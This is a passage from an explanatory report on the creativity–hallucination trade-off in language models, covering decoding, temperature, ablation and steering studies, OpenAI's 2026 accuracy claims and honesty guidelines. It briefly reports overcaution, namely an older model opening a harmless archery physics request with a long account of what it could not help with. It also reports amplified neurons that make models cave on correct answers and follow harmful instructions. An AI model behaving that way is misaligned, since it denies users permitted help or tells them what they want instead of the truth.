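| Greedy decoding | 31.4 | 30.0 | 86.9% |
| Random sampling from the top words | 36.2 | 34.5 | 75.3% |
| DoLa | 32.8 | 32.3 | 87.3% |
| Context-aware decoding | 29.2 | 21.7 | 90.4% |
| CoDe | 35.6 | 29.9 | 90.8% |

CoDe came close to random sampling on diversity and had the highest share of faithful replies. It was no better than greedy decoding at using the source without copying it, so it overcame only part of the trade-off. Five people compared the methods' replies in 200 conversations. For creativity, they preferred CoDe 1.25 times as often as greedy decoding, and for naturalness, 1.5 times as often.

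The gain in faithfulness over greedy decoding fell from 2.4 points for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to 1.6 for one with 7 billion and 0.7 for one with 14 billion. Much larger current models may gain even less.

DoLa scored slightly higher than greedy decoding on diversity here, but Banerjee and colleagues found that it lowered diversity in stories. Their baseline used random sampling, which may explain the difference.

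CoDe could suit a hospital chatbot that answers patients' questions from an approved leaflet. It is less useful to a novelist inventing a plot, because there is no source text to be faithful to.

### How far temperature controls creativity

Raising the temperature, the usual way to get more varied writing, has a weak effect on stories. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024), in *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, gave Llama 2 the prompt "Write a story." at seven temperatures from almost zero to 2. They asked 36 people to rate the results on five-point scales. Each additional unit of temperature raised novelty by about 0.3 points and made the stories about 0.24 points harder to follow.

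Newer models also write similar stories at different temperatures. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared stories by ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, with stories people had written on Reddit for the same prompts. Software compared a story with two others and picked the one with the more similar narrative. For most of the larger models, when one of the two came from the same model as the original, the software picked it 80% to 90% of the time. When the original and one of the two were by people, it picked the human story only 30.8% of the time. Changing the temperature or telling the models what to avoid did little to make their stories more varied.

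High temperatures eventually make text incoherent. *Before and After Temperature* (2026) reports that for Llama-3.1-8B, a temperature of 1.5 raised the number of words or word pieces sharing 95% of the probability at each step from about 1 to about 131. With so many candidates, the model often picks a word that doesn't fit.

Temperature has more effect on some other creative tasks. *How Creative Are Large Language Models in Generating Molecules?* (2026) found that raising temperature from 0.25 to 1.0 gave more varied molecules without making more of them invalid, though higher settings broke the design constraints. A molecule can count as new if only a few atoms differ, but changing a few words in a story usually leaves its plot the same. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) found no clear relationship between temperature and convergent creativity.

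Training can increase variety in fiction more than raising the temperature does. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to write diverse stories produced more variety at a temperature of 0.8 than the ordinary version did at 1.2.

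## Evidence that invention and error share parts of the model

The tests on stories and code compared what models wrote with and without a remedy, so they couldn't show whether invented plots and invented facts come from the same parts of a model. If they do, it would be hard to remove one without losing some of the other. Experiments on the internals of two small models suggest that there is some overlap.

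### The claim that hallucination is creativity

OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said in 2023 that much of the value of systems like ChatGPT is tied to their hallucinating, according to ITPro's *OpenAI's Sam Altman*. He argued that people can already look things up in databases, while these systems can come up with new ideas.

Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Large Language Model Hallucination via a Creativity Perspective*, make a similar case with historical examples of apparent errors that led to discoveries. He, Zhang and Cheng (2025), in *Shakespearean Sparks*, repeat the example of Copernicus, whose theory that the Earth circles the Sun was first considered heresy. Because he was right about that, the example shows that people can mistake a true idea for a false one, not that a false idea can be useful.

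Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) make a stronger argument in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, based on how models write. They point out that a model limited to what its training data directly supports would never write anything new. To write something new, a model has to produce some text that the data makes unlikely, and the task determines whether that text counts as originality or fabrication.

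In *"Hallucinating" AIs Sound Creative, but Let's Not Celebrate Being Wrong*, Oliver Bown, who researches creative machines at the University of New South Wales, replied to Altman that people manage to be creative without getting their facts wrong. He describes creativity as a search that needs both generation and evaluation. In a brainstorming session, people first collect ideas without judging them and later decide which are good. Bown thinks GPT-4 is a powerful generator that leaves the final judgment to the user. One supermarket's recipe app suggested a drink that would have produced chlorine gas. However original the recipe was, it also failed as a creative idea, because users wanted something they could drink.

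The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) adds that creativity is deliberate and need not violate accuracy, while hallucinations are usually unintended.

These positions are more compatible than they sound, because Altman and Jiang mainly discuss where ideas come from, while Bown discusses what happens to them afterwards. A model could use the same mechanisms to produce a plot and a fake court case, and a later check could still keep the plot and reject the case.

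### A formula that assumes the trade-off

Mohsin and colleagues express the conflict between accuracy and creativity as an equation:

$$A + \alpha C = \kappa$$

$A$ is a model's accuracy, $C$ is its creativity, $\kappa$ is its total capacity, and $\alpha$ is a positive number giving the accuracy lost for each unit of creativity gained. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\kappa$ is 1, a model with an accuracy of 0.9 has a creativity of 0.2, and raising its creativity to 0.4 lowers its accuracy to 0.8.

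The paper proves theorems about other causes of hallucination, but it assumes this equation, introducing it with "a natural framework posits". It then derives $dA = -\alpha\,dC$, meaning that accuracy falls as creativity rises, but this only restates the assumption.

$\kappa$ can also vary between models. If better training raised it to 1.1, the model in the example could keep its accuracy of 0.9 and reach a creativity of 0.4. The equation is therefore consistent with HARPO's results, in which a training method made a small model better at creative writing while lowering its detected hallucinations. But unless someone measures $\kappa$ separately, no result could contradict the equation.

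The paper also uses $\alpha$ for two different things. In the equation, $\alpha$ is how much accuracy a model loses when it becomes more creative, which depends on the model. In the discussion, $\alpha$ depends on the task, with a low value for medical diagnosis and a high one for fiction, but a hospital's priorities can't change how much accuracy a model loses.

*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) proves a narrower trade-off. In its setting, an algorithm sees a growing number of valid strings from an unknown language and has to generate new ones. An algorithm that only wrote "I am a language model" would make no errors but cover almost none of the language. The paper proves that for most collections of possible languages, a large class of models, including those that predict the next token, can't learn both to avoid every invalid string and to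 cover every valid one. This obstacle disappears if the training data also includes strings labelled as invalid. Feedback on wrong answers late in training might therefore reduce errors without narrowing a model's output.

Accepting more errors doesn't always produce more variety. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) constructs a collection of languages for which no algorithm can guarantee covering more than a vanishing share of the valid strings, no matter how often it is allowed to produce invalid ones. This suggests that there is no fixed rate at which any model can trade accuracy for creativity. But these languages are mathematical constructions, and covering all valid strings is not the same as writing inventively, so the proofs don't show how a chatbot's stories relate to its factual errors.

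### Neutralising the parts that matter for stories

*Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* (Glazer, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) tested the connection directly in two open-weight models from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

Each layer of these models has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier in the text, and a larger block called an MLP, which processes each token separately. Every head and block adds a list of numbers to a running total, and the next word depends on the final total. The researchers treated each head as one component but divided each MLP block into four, because neutralising a whole block damaged the model's general ability to predict text.

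They neutralised, or ablated, a component by replacing its contribution with its average over a reference set of texts, so that it no longer responded to the text the model was processing.

They first neutralised one component at a time while the models wrote stories for two tests. In one, the model gets three words, such as "petrol", "diesel" and "pump", and writes up to five sentences that avoid the obvious plot, here filling up a car. Software scores the story's surprise by how much the meaning changes from each sentence to the next. The other test is CS4, the set of stories with many constraints, judged by GPT-4. The researchers ranked the components on each test by how much creativity fell without them, then selected the ten with the best average rank across the two tests.

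They then neutralised these ten, again one at a time, while the models answered 2,000 questions each from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and Natural Questions, a set of real searches. For several of the ten, this raised accuracy on both sets far more than neutralising any of 200 randomly chosen components typically did. For example, when asked which country hosted the 2006 World Cup, Qwen answered Italy, which won it. Neutralising any one of three components changed the answer to Germany.

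This result is unlikely to be luck. If the ten components were no different from the 200 random ones, two or more would beat all 200 only about 0.2% of the time. The models also predicted ordinary text almost as well as before, and their answers stayed about the same length.

A stricter control would use components that matter just as much for some other skill, such as translation, because most components probably have little effect on any one task. The paper's charts also show only the components for which neutralising improved accuracy more than the control did. The rest of the ten matter for stories too, and if neutralising them did not improve accuracy, that would be evidence that creativity and error are partly separate.

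Some of the corrected answers weren't hallucinations, because an answer counted as right only if it exactly matched an accepted one. When asked in which decade the New Model Army was created, Qwen answered "1645", the correct year, before ablation and "1640s" afterward. In another case, its answer changed from "clothing" to "skirt". Ablation may therefore have made the models better at giving answers in the expected form, as well as more truthful.

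### Steering toward and away from creativity

For the second experiment, Glazer and colleagues had the models write stories from 50 sets of three words. One prompt asked for an unconventional story and the other for a straightforward one. The researchers recorded the running totals at one middle layer, known as activations, and averaged them over each story. The steering vector is the difference between the averages for the two kinds of story:

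$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{creative}} - \bar{h}_{\text{standard}}$$

They then added a multiple of this vector to the activations at every token the model wrote:

$$h' = h + s\,v$$

A positive strength $s$ pushes the model toward creative writing, and a negative one away from it. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but suppose they had only two, averaging (3, 1) for creative stories and (1, 2) for standard ones. The vector would be the difference, (2, −1), and adding it at a strength of 0.5 would change an activation of (1, 2) to (2, 1.5).

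| Strength | Llama, trivia accuracy | Llama, story surprise | Qwen, trivia accuracy | Qwen, story surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 54.2% | 0.039 | 50.0% | 0.058 |
| −1 | 51.1% | 0.047 | 49.5% | 0.072 |
| 0 | 50.2% | 0.051 | 45.0% | 0.079 |
| +1 | 46.2% | 0.053 | 37.5% | 0.078 |
| +2 | 44.0% | 0.057 | 33.8% | 0.083 |

Accuracy and surprise generally moved in opposite directions. At a strength of −2, accuracy rose by four points in Llama and five in Qwen, while surprise fell by about a quarter in both. This result is the most convincing part of the experiment, because simply disturbing a model probably wouldn't make it more accurate.

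The results for positive strengths are weaker evidence. Qwen lost a quarter of its correct answers at a strength of +2, but surprise rose by only 5%. At +1, surprise didn't rise at all. The paper's main chart rescales both measures to the same height, which makes the gain in surprise look as large as the loss in accuracy. The researchers checked answer length for ablation but not for steering, so shorter answers that happened to match the expected ones may explain part of the change in accuracy.

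Surprise is a crude measure of creativity, since a story that jumps between unrelated topics would score well even if it made no sense. But the same vector also affected two tests of divergent creativity. In a test of unusual uses for everyday objects, steering toward creativity raised Llama's score from 19.29 to 28.57 and Qwen's from 10.08 to 10.51. In a test that asks for unrelated words, Qwen's score rose from 68.10 to 73.67, while Llama's barely changed.

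### How similar the two directions are

The researchers built a second vector from answers to 500 trivia questions by subtracting the average activations for correct answers from those for wrong ones. They compared it with the creativity vector using the cosine, which is 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. As a control, they made a third vector from positive and negative film reviews.

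| Pair of directions | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Creativity and hallucination | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Creativity and sentiment | −0.46 | −0.07 |
| Hallucination and sentiment | −0.39 | −0.13 |

The similarity between creativity and hallucination clearly stands out in Llama. It is less exceptional in Qwen than it looks, because the sign of the sentiment vector is arbitrary, and subtracting positive reviews from negative ones would have turned −0.46 into 0.46. A single control also can't show how similar two unrelated vectors usually are.

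The two directions may both track something simpler than invention, namely uncertainty about the next word. Mohsin and colleagues note that a model's probabilities can spread over many words either because it lacks knowledge or because the text could reasonably continue in many ways. A direction that tracks this uncertainty might separate wrong answers from right ones and unconventional stories from plain ones.

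*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) suggests another explanation, which is that models tend to give users whatever they ask for. In each of six models, the researchersidentified a small set of neurons (individual units inside MLP blocks) whose activity helped to predict false answers. These sets made up fewer than 0.1% of the neurons. In Gemma-3-27B, they separated right from wrong trivia answers with 83.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Amplifying them generally made models more likely to accept false premises, abandon correct answers when challenged and follow harmful instructions. The same tendency could lead a model to interpret an invented blood test for a doctor and to write a story about one for a novelist. But the researchers didn't test creative writing, so the connection to fiction is speculative.

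Hallucination may not have one general direction in a model's activations. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, studied invented references to scientific papers in Qwen2.5-32B. They trained separate classifiers on the model's activations to recognize wrong authors, titles, years, venues and document identifiers. Each classifier ranked a wrong entry above a right one 81% to 92% of the time on its own field, but only 46% to 59% of the time on the other fields, close to the 50% expected by chance.

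Suppressing the neurons linked to wrong titles raised the share of correct titles from 76.3% to 82.8%, while suppressing random neurons lowered it to 59.9%. The test used only about 100 references, so the gain is about six titles. Still, the classifiers' failure to transfer suggests that a vector built from trivia answers might do little to prevent invented citations in a legal brief.

### Looking for the best layer to stop at

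He and colleagues looked for the trade-off across a model's layers. Software can take a prediction from an earlier layer instead of the last one. The researchers did this with four Llama models of 1 to 13 billion parameters, collecting 50 answers to each of 856 questions that had at least three accepted answers.

The hallucination score is the share of wrong answers. Creativity is the number of different meanings among the correct ones. The researchers rescaled creativity to run from 0 to 1 and gave the two scores equal weight:

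$$\text{balance} = 0.5 \times \text{creativity} + 0.5 \times (1 - \text{hallucination})$$

If 20 of the 50 answers are wrong and the rescaled creativity is 0.5, the balance is 0.25 + 0.30, or 0.55.

Creativity and hallucination both rose when the temperature increased from 0.6 to 1.0. The scoring method does not cause them to rise together. Only correct answers count toward creativity, so more errors leave fewer answers in which to find variety.

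The best balance often came well before the last layer. It was at layer 4 in the 1-billion-parameter model, around layer 8 of 32 in the 7-billion one, and around layer 4 of 40 in the 13-billion one. In the 8-billion model, layer 30 scored highest, but the researchers recommend stopping much earlier to save computation. These results are consistent with Banerjee and colleagues' finding that the clearest signs of divergent solutions appear in early layers.

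The best layer depends on weighting accuracy and creativity equally, however, and a hospital that gave accuracy nine-tenths of the weight might get a different one. The creativity score is also narrow, because accepted answers can be different names for the same thing. "Kiel Canal" and "Nord-Ostsee-Kanal" might count as two creative answers to a question about a canal in Germany. The definition also doesn't capture originality in open-ended work, as He and colleagues acknowledge. Their finding that larger models were both more creative and more prone to hallucination is hard to interpret, since the four models come from different generations of Llama.

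### Why checking can improve both

A method could still improve accuracy and variety together, even though steering along one direction trades one for the other. Steering applies the same change to every token, so all of the output becomes bolder or more cautious. Checking the output leaves the generator unchanged and adds the evaluation that Bown considers missing.

Suppose a doctor asks a model for possible causes of a patient's confusion. In this made-up example, a cautious setting produces 10 suggestions, 8 of them sound, and a bold setting produces 20, 14 of them sound. The bold list offers more variety but is less accurate (70% instead of 80%). If the model then checks the bold list and removes five of the six bad suggestions and, by mistake, one good one, 14 suggestions remain, 13 of them sound. The checked list is longer than the cautious one and more accurate, at 93%.

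Chain of Verification works on factual questions by removing false claims from a draft. In separate experiments, Banerjee and colleagues found that it also tended to increase variety in code and stories. Removing false claims can't explain the effect on stories, since a plot has none to remove. Revising a draft may instead give the model another chance to move away from its first idea.

Steering Qwen toward creativity makes it less accurate than the unsteered model, but training can also produce a newer model that is better at both, as some of OpenAI's 2026 releases were. Glazer and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they call the trade-off a structural property of how current models work. They tested two small models on short trivia answers, and they acknowledge that larger models and longer answers could behave differently.

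### Separate creative and factual modes

Glazer and colleagues suggest separating a model's creative and factual modes more clearly by routing requests through different parts of the model, stating in the prompt which mode applies, or training the model in a way that discourages overlap between the two. They did not build or test any of these options. A mode that covered a whole conversation would not suit a novelist who pauses a story to ask about a real deadline.

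Steering already offers a rough version of this, because software can add the vector for one request and leave it out for the next. A hospital running its own copy of Qwen could steer it away from creativity without affecting anyone's stories. The benefit would be modest, since even at a strength of −2 Qwen got half the trivia questions wrong. Steering could also make the model worse at suggesting unusual diagnoses, a creative task that doctors may want help with.

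## OpenAI's default chat models of 2026: medical and legal accuracy alongside fiction

Most people who use a chatbot open ChatGPT and use its default model, rather than steering activations or picking a different model for each task. That one model therefore has to answer their questions about drug doses and write their bedtime stories. OpenAI replaced it in March, May and August 2026, each time reporting fewer factual errors in medicine, law and finance, but published much less about how the new models wrote fiction.

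### Fewer errors and fewer refusals in March

GPT-5.3 Instant came out on March 3. "Instant" models answer quickly, with little reasoning beforehand. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) gives results from two internal tests, one on higher-stakes subjects and one on conversations in which ChatGPT users had reported a factual error.

| Test | Fall in hallucinations with web search | Fall without web search |
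|---|---|---|
| Medicine, law, finance and similar subjects | 26.8% | 19.7% |
| Conversations that users had flagged | 22.5% | 9.6% |

The reductions were larger with web search, so part of the gain probably came from better use of what the model found online. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked about the biggest signing of the 2025–26 baseball offseason. GPT-5.2 Instant named Juan Soto's contract with the Mets, which was from the previous offseason, while GPT-5.3 Instant named Kyle Tucker's with the Dodgers.

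The new model also refused fewer requests. Models usually make fewer errors when they decline more questions, but these refusals were about safety, so a model can make fewer of them and still admit when it doesn't know something. When a user asked for trajectory calculations for "a really long-distance archery scenario", GPT-5.2 Instant began with a long account of what it couldn't help with, because real archery can hurt people. GPT-5.3 Instant began with the physics.

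GPT-5.3 Instant hallucinated less than GPT-5.2 Instant but scored slightly lower on health advice. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports scores of 54.1% for the new model and 55.4% for the older one on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations, each with a list of grading criteria. Their answers were about the same length. The new model was 4.0 points better at hedging when the uncertainty was unavoidable, but 10.1 points worse at asking for more information before referring someone for care. An answer can fail in this second way without making a false claim, for example by sending a patient to the hospital without asking about symptoms.

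### What a 52.5% cut means

GPT-5.5 Instant became the default chat model on May 5, 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) reports that the model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in especially difficult conversations that users had flagged.

These are relative reductions, so their practical effect depends on the initial error rate. The table applies the 52.5% reduction to two assumed error rates. The second row is based on the assumptions that each answer contains 20 claims and that errors occur independently.

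| | If 10% of claims were false before | If 1% of claims were false before |
|---|---|---|
| False claims per 1,000, before and after | 100, 47.5 | 10, 4.75 |
| Answers with at least one false claim, before and after | 88%, 62% | 18%, 9% |

The same headline would describe both the first case, in which most answers would still contain a false claim, and the second, in which about nine in ten would contain none.

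OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) charts the rates per claim and per response, which the announcement leaves out. It cautions that these rates don't show how often ChatGPT makes mistakes in ordinary use, because OpenAI chose prompts likely to cause hallucinations. The tests are internal, so outsiders can't rerun them.

The announcement also combines medicine, law and finance into a single figure. If each field started with the same number of false claims, cuts of 80% in finance, 60% in medicine and 17.5% in law would average 52.5%. A law firm therefore can't tell from the announcement whether the model now makes far fewer false claims about law or only slightly fewer.

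Another AI model with web access identified the errors. If it missed the same share of errors in both models' answers, the relative reduction is still accurate. But if GPT-5.5 Instant invents fewer legal cases and misdescribes more real ones, the grader would probably miss a larger share of its errors, and the improvement would look larger than it was.

An example OpenAI used to showcase GPT-5.5 Instant shows why false claims can be hard to count. A user asked whether some algebra looked right. The model replied that it was correct, then checked the solution, found that it failed, identified the mistake and solved the equation correctly. The user got the right answer, but a strict count would include the initial statement that the algebra was correct as a false claim.

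Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* raises a different concern, that people may trust a more accurate model too much. Suppose a lawyer used to catch 80 of every 100 false claims and missed 20. With 52.5% fewer false claims, there would be 47.5 instead of 100. If the lawyer relaxed and caught only half of them, about 24 would get through, more than before.

### Whether shorter answers explain the fall

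The phrase "52.5% fewer hallucinated claims" could refer to a count, which depends on both the number of claims and the share that are false. OpenAI described the answers of GPT-5.5 Instant as "tighter", and a model that writes less has fewer chances to be wrong. If the new answers contained 20% fewer claims, the share of false ones would have fallen by only 41%.

GPT-5.5 Instant gave longer health answers on average than GPT-5.3 Instant, so shorter answers are an unlikely explanation for the May result in medicine. On HealthBench, GPT-5.5 Instant averaged 1,922 characters per answer and GPT-5.3 Instant 1,724. On HealthBench Professional, a related test of tasks for clinicians, the averages were 2,775 and 2,285. OpenAI did not publish lengths for legal answers.

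OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an updated GPT-5.6 Sol for Plus and Pro subscribers and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna as the new default for Free and Go users. On medical, legal and financial prompts, Sol's responses were about 68% less likely than GPT-5.5 Instant's to contain a factual error, and Luna's were 62% less likely. These August models also wrote less on most health questions.

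This measure counts responses with at least one error, so shorter answers have an advantage. Sol's HealthBench answers were 21% shorter than those of GPT-5.5 Instant. If errors are independent and equally likely throughout an answer, cutting its length by 21% lowers the chance of at least one error by at most 21%. If the difference in length was similar in the August test, most of the 68% reduction must have come from something else, such as better use of sources.

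Shorter answers can also leave out something useful. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked about cycling to Ocean Beach in San Francisco without getting soaked. GPT-5.5 Instant mentioned an official warning about high surf and rip currents there. Sol left it out, and OpenAI judged Sol's answer stronger because it kept only what the rider needed. That seems fair for a bike ride, but in an answer about a new medicine, leaving out a warning the patient hadn't asked about could be a serious mistake.

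### GPT-6 Sol and Luna

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the August update, shows that Luna, the smaller model, improved unevenly. Its factual error rate fell by more than 60% on high-stakes prompts but by only about 30% on fact-heavy conversations and on conversations that users had flagged. Sol's fell by roughly 60% on all three sets. A novelist using Luna to check a historical detail might therefore see less improvement than a patient asking it about a drug.

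GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna followed in September. OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT‑6 Sol and Luna* that it trained them with methods similar to those behind GPT-6 Astra, its largest model at the time. Gangwar (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's new GPT-6 Sol and Luna models are faster, better* that GPT-6 Sol made half as many mistakes as GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's internal tests. Luna also improved, but seemed to do best at higher effort settings, which matters to people who want a quick answer.

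The new models launched in ChatGPT Work and Codex, which OpenAI sells for office tasks and programming. Those products kept the July version of GPT-5.6 Sol when the chat version changed in August, so the comparison may be with the July version. If so, the gain over the more accurate August chat version could be smaller.

The announced reductions of 26.8%, 52.5%, 68% and 50% can't be combined into a reliable total. The first applies to a hallucination rate, the second to claims, the third to responses and the fourth to "mistakes", and the prompts may have changed between announcements. Multiplying them together would give a 94% fall in errors in under seven months, but nobody measured that. Errors have clearly fallen, though, which matches the drop in guessing that Artificial Analysis measured between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

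OpenAI has since published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on October 7 and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for a model called GPT-6.1 Terra, on October 26. Both give results for HealthBench and for hallucinations in cases flagged by users. Users flag errors on every subject, so the hallucination test can't replace one on medicine and law.

### What the health scores add

HealthBench checks more than false statements. Its criteria, which physicians wrote, also cover whether an answer is complete, expresses doubt properly and recognizes an emergency. Long answers tend to meet more criteria, so since May OpenAI has adjusted the scores for length:

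$$\text{adjusted} = \text{raw} - c \times \frac{L - 2000}{500}$$

Here $L$ is the average length in characters and $c$ is the penalty for each extra 500 characters, which is 1.47 points on HealthBench Professional. GPT-5.6 Sol had a raw score of 56.6 there with an average length of 2,894, so it lost 2.6 points and ended at 54.0. The table shows adjusted scores. (They are lower than the March figures partly because OpenAI also updated the test.)

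| Model | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 49.6 | 21.6 | 37.6 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 50.6 | 23.3 | 35.7 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 49.6 | 20.2 | 32.9 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 51.4 | 22.9 | 38.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (August) | 53.3 | 28.7 | 44.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | 55.0 | 31.4 | 54.0 |

GPT-5.5 Instant scored 5.5 points higher than GPT-5.3 Instant on the Professional test but only 0.8 points higher than GPT-5.1 Instant, so most of the gain made up for declines in the two previous models. Sol's gain in August was much larger, at 15.6 points. On the main HealthBench test, Sol gained 3.6 points, but its raw score rose by only 1.2 and the rest came from the adjustment for shorter answers.

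OpenAI also compared its models with doctors in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). Physicians wrote answers to health conversations with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Other physicians then reviewed 3,500 responses and rated those from GPT-5.5 Instant above those from physicians and older models. They also found that it failed less often to mention warning signs or ask for missing information. Karan Singhal of OpenAI, quoted in *Better Call Sol the Workhorse*, said the same held for GPT-5.6. This is strong evidence that the models write good answers to written questions, but weaker evidence about care in a clinic, where a doctor can examine the patient and ask a follow-up question instead of composing a complete reply.

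OpenAI's evidence from actual use is harder to interpret. In June, the company reported that the share of health responses with at least one flagged factual problem had fallen by 71% in two months. The figure covers billions of messages a week, far more than any test, but it comes from automated monitors that flag possible errors. It also compares two periods rather than two models answering the same questions, so some of the drop could be due to a change in what people asked.

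These releases include no similar set of results for law. OpenAI's main legal evidence concerns Astra for Law, which has its own instructions and search index. For the default models, it reports law only as part of the combined high-stakes figures.

### One poem as evidence of better writing

The March announcement also described GPT-5.3 Instant as a stronger writer of fiction and other imaginative prose. Its evidence was one pair of poems about a Philadelphia mailman on his last day before retirement. GPT-5.2 Instant wrote that his hands trembled from "the tenderness of leaving" his life's work. GPT-5.3 Instant described a stoop with a chipped blue rail, a dog waiting at a gate and forty years of other people's news. OpenAI preferred the second poem because it builds emotion through observed detail.

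The second poem is probably better, but one example can't show that the new model writes better in general, especially when OpenAI, which sells the model, chose and judged the example. If the two models were equally good and OpenAI had tried ten prompts, the new model would have won five on average, and OpenAI could have picked any of those to show. The accuracy figures have problems too, but they at least summarize performance on whole sets of prompts.

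The poems also have a lot in common. In both, the houses or streets lean in, someone waves, the mailman's load is light, and the poem lingers on his hands at the final stop. GPT-5.3 Instant executed much the same idea better, which would fit D K and Hatzel's finding that large models, including GPT-5.2, keep returning to similar narratives.

The model invented the chipped blue rail in the poem, and an equally specific invention in a patient's record would be a hallucination. If the poem is typical, GPT-5.3 Instant became better at inventing details in fiction while inventing fewer of them in answers about medicine and law. That would mean the overlap Glazer and colleagues found inside two small models doesn't force a trade-off in released products.

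There is little independent evidence to confirm it. Tests of these chat models' fiction are hard to find, and the May and August announcements contain no fiction samples, so the largest reported improvements in accuracy came without any public check on the models' stories. A useful test would give successive default models the same hundred story prompts, collect several stories for each prompt, and have readers rate them without knowing which model wrote them. Software could compare the plots for variety, and the same models could answer medical and legal questions.

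### How a model knows when it may invent

A default model has to infer from the conversation whether the user wants invented content, so developers describe in public documents how their models should behave and train them to do so.

The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec instruct models not to mislead users by default, but a user can override this, for example by asking for a role-play. For creative writing, they encourage originality and some risk-taking with theme and structure. For factual questions, they rank responses from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Most benchmarks would score the last three equally.

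Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, applies its honesty rules only to sincere assertions, which are genuine claims that something is true. The rules do not cover performative assertions, which both sides understand are not direct expressions of the speaker's own views, such as a line of dialogue or an argument in a persuasive essay.

This distinction works well for the novelist, because a courtroom scene is performative and the answer to a question about real law is sincere. ChatGPT was also making a sincere assertion when it falsely assured Steven Schwartz that *Varghese* was real.

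The rules can't prevent that kind of error by themselves, because they specify when a model should be accurate but don't supply the facts. A model that treats every legal question as sincere can still get the law wrong.

The distinction between performative and sincere statements is harder to apply to legal briefs because they contain both. A lawyer who asks for the most persuasive argument for a tenant wants advocacy, so the model need not agree with the argument, but the judge will take every citation in it as a statement of fact. The model has to apply the distinction to each claim separately, because if it treated the whole brief as performative, it could justify inventing a precedent.

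Sometimes a request doesn't make clear what the model may invent. Suppose a law student asks for "a realistic judgment about a landlord who kept a deposit after a flood, with citations". For a short story, the model could invent everything. For a mock trial, the student needs invented parties but real precedents. For an essay on housing law, the judgment has to be real. The student hasn't said which of these they want. If the model wrongly assumes they need real law, it produces a dull story. If it wrongly assumes they want fiction, a fake case could end up in an essay.

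The archery example was similarly ambiguous, since a "scenario" could be a real shot or a scene in a novel. GPT-5.3 Instant sensibly gave the basic formula and then asked whether the scenario was realistic or fictional. A model could ask the student the same question, or it could write the judgment with real precedents where it can find them and label any invented case as invented. The label would also help anyone who later read the judgment without the conversation that produced it.

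## How much error each use can accept

The same hallucination rate can be harmless in one use and dangerous in another. Much of the difference comes from how often a claim is wrong, how many claims the output contains, how likely someone is to catch an error, and what an error costs if nobody does. Multiplying the four gives the expected harm from one output:

$$H = n \times p \times (1-c) \times h$$

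Here $n$ is the number of claims, $p$ is the share that are wrong, $c$ is the chance that someone catches a wrong claim, and $h$ is the average harm from a wrong claim that no one catches.

### How errors add up in a document

Suppose a legal brief has 12 citations, each 1% likely to be false, and a clinical note has 30 sentences, each with the 1.47% chance of a hallucination measured in the CREOLA study. If errors are independent, the chances that each document contains at least one are

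$$1 - 0.99^{12} \approx 11\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1 - 0.9853^{30} \approx 36\%$$

So about one brief in nine and more than one note in three would contain an error before anyone checked it. These figures would be lower if errors clustered. For example, if hallucinated sentences always came in pairs, only about 20% of notes would contain any, although the total number of errors would be the same.

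How often a lawyer files a false citation depends as much on checking as on the tool's error rate. The brief contains 0.12 false citations on average. A lawyer who reads every cited case and catches 95% of the false ones files a false citation about once in 170 briefs, while one who catches a third does so about once in 12. If their firm accepts one false citation per 1,000 briefs, the first lawyer can use a tool that gets one citation in 600 wrong, but the second needs one that gets only one in 8,000 wrong.

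The product is an average cost, so it hides rare disasters. A thousand errors costing $100 each count the same as a single error costing $100,000. The product also leaves out benefits, so a tool that never answered would look ideal.

Omissions don't fit the formula well either, because they aren't among the claims in the output. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that a lawyer can check a quotation against the record, but can find a missing precedent only by redoing the research. The paper also objects that statistics can't settle whether a particular document is sound. That is true for a judge reading one brief, but a firm choosing a tool for a thousand briefs still needs to know how often the tool fails.

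### Six uses compared

| Use | Errors that matter most | Who checks | Cost if missed | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court citation | Invented case, false quotation, misgrounding | The lawyer who signs, then the opponent and the judge | Wasted fees, a penalty, possibly a wrong ruling | Citation lookup, then reading the cited passage |
| Medication line in a note | Wrong drug or dose, false allergy, missing drug | The doctor who signs | Injury or death | Comparison with the recording and the prescription record |
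| Patient's question to a chatbot | False reassurance, wrong dose, missing warning | Often nobody | Injury or delayed care | Search, abstention, and questions back to the patient |
| List of possible diagnoses | Missing a dangerous disease, invented findings | The doctor, by examination and tests | A missed disease or an unnecessary test | A wide list, with each item checked against the record |
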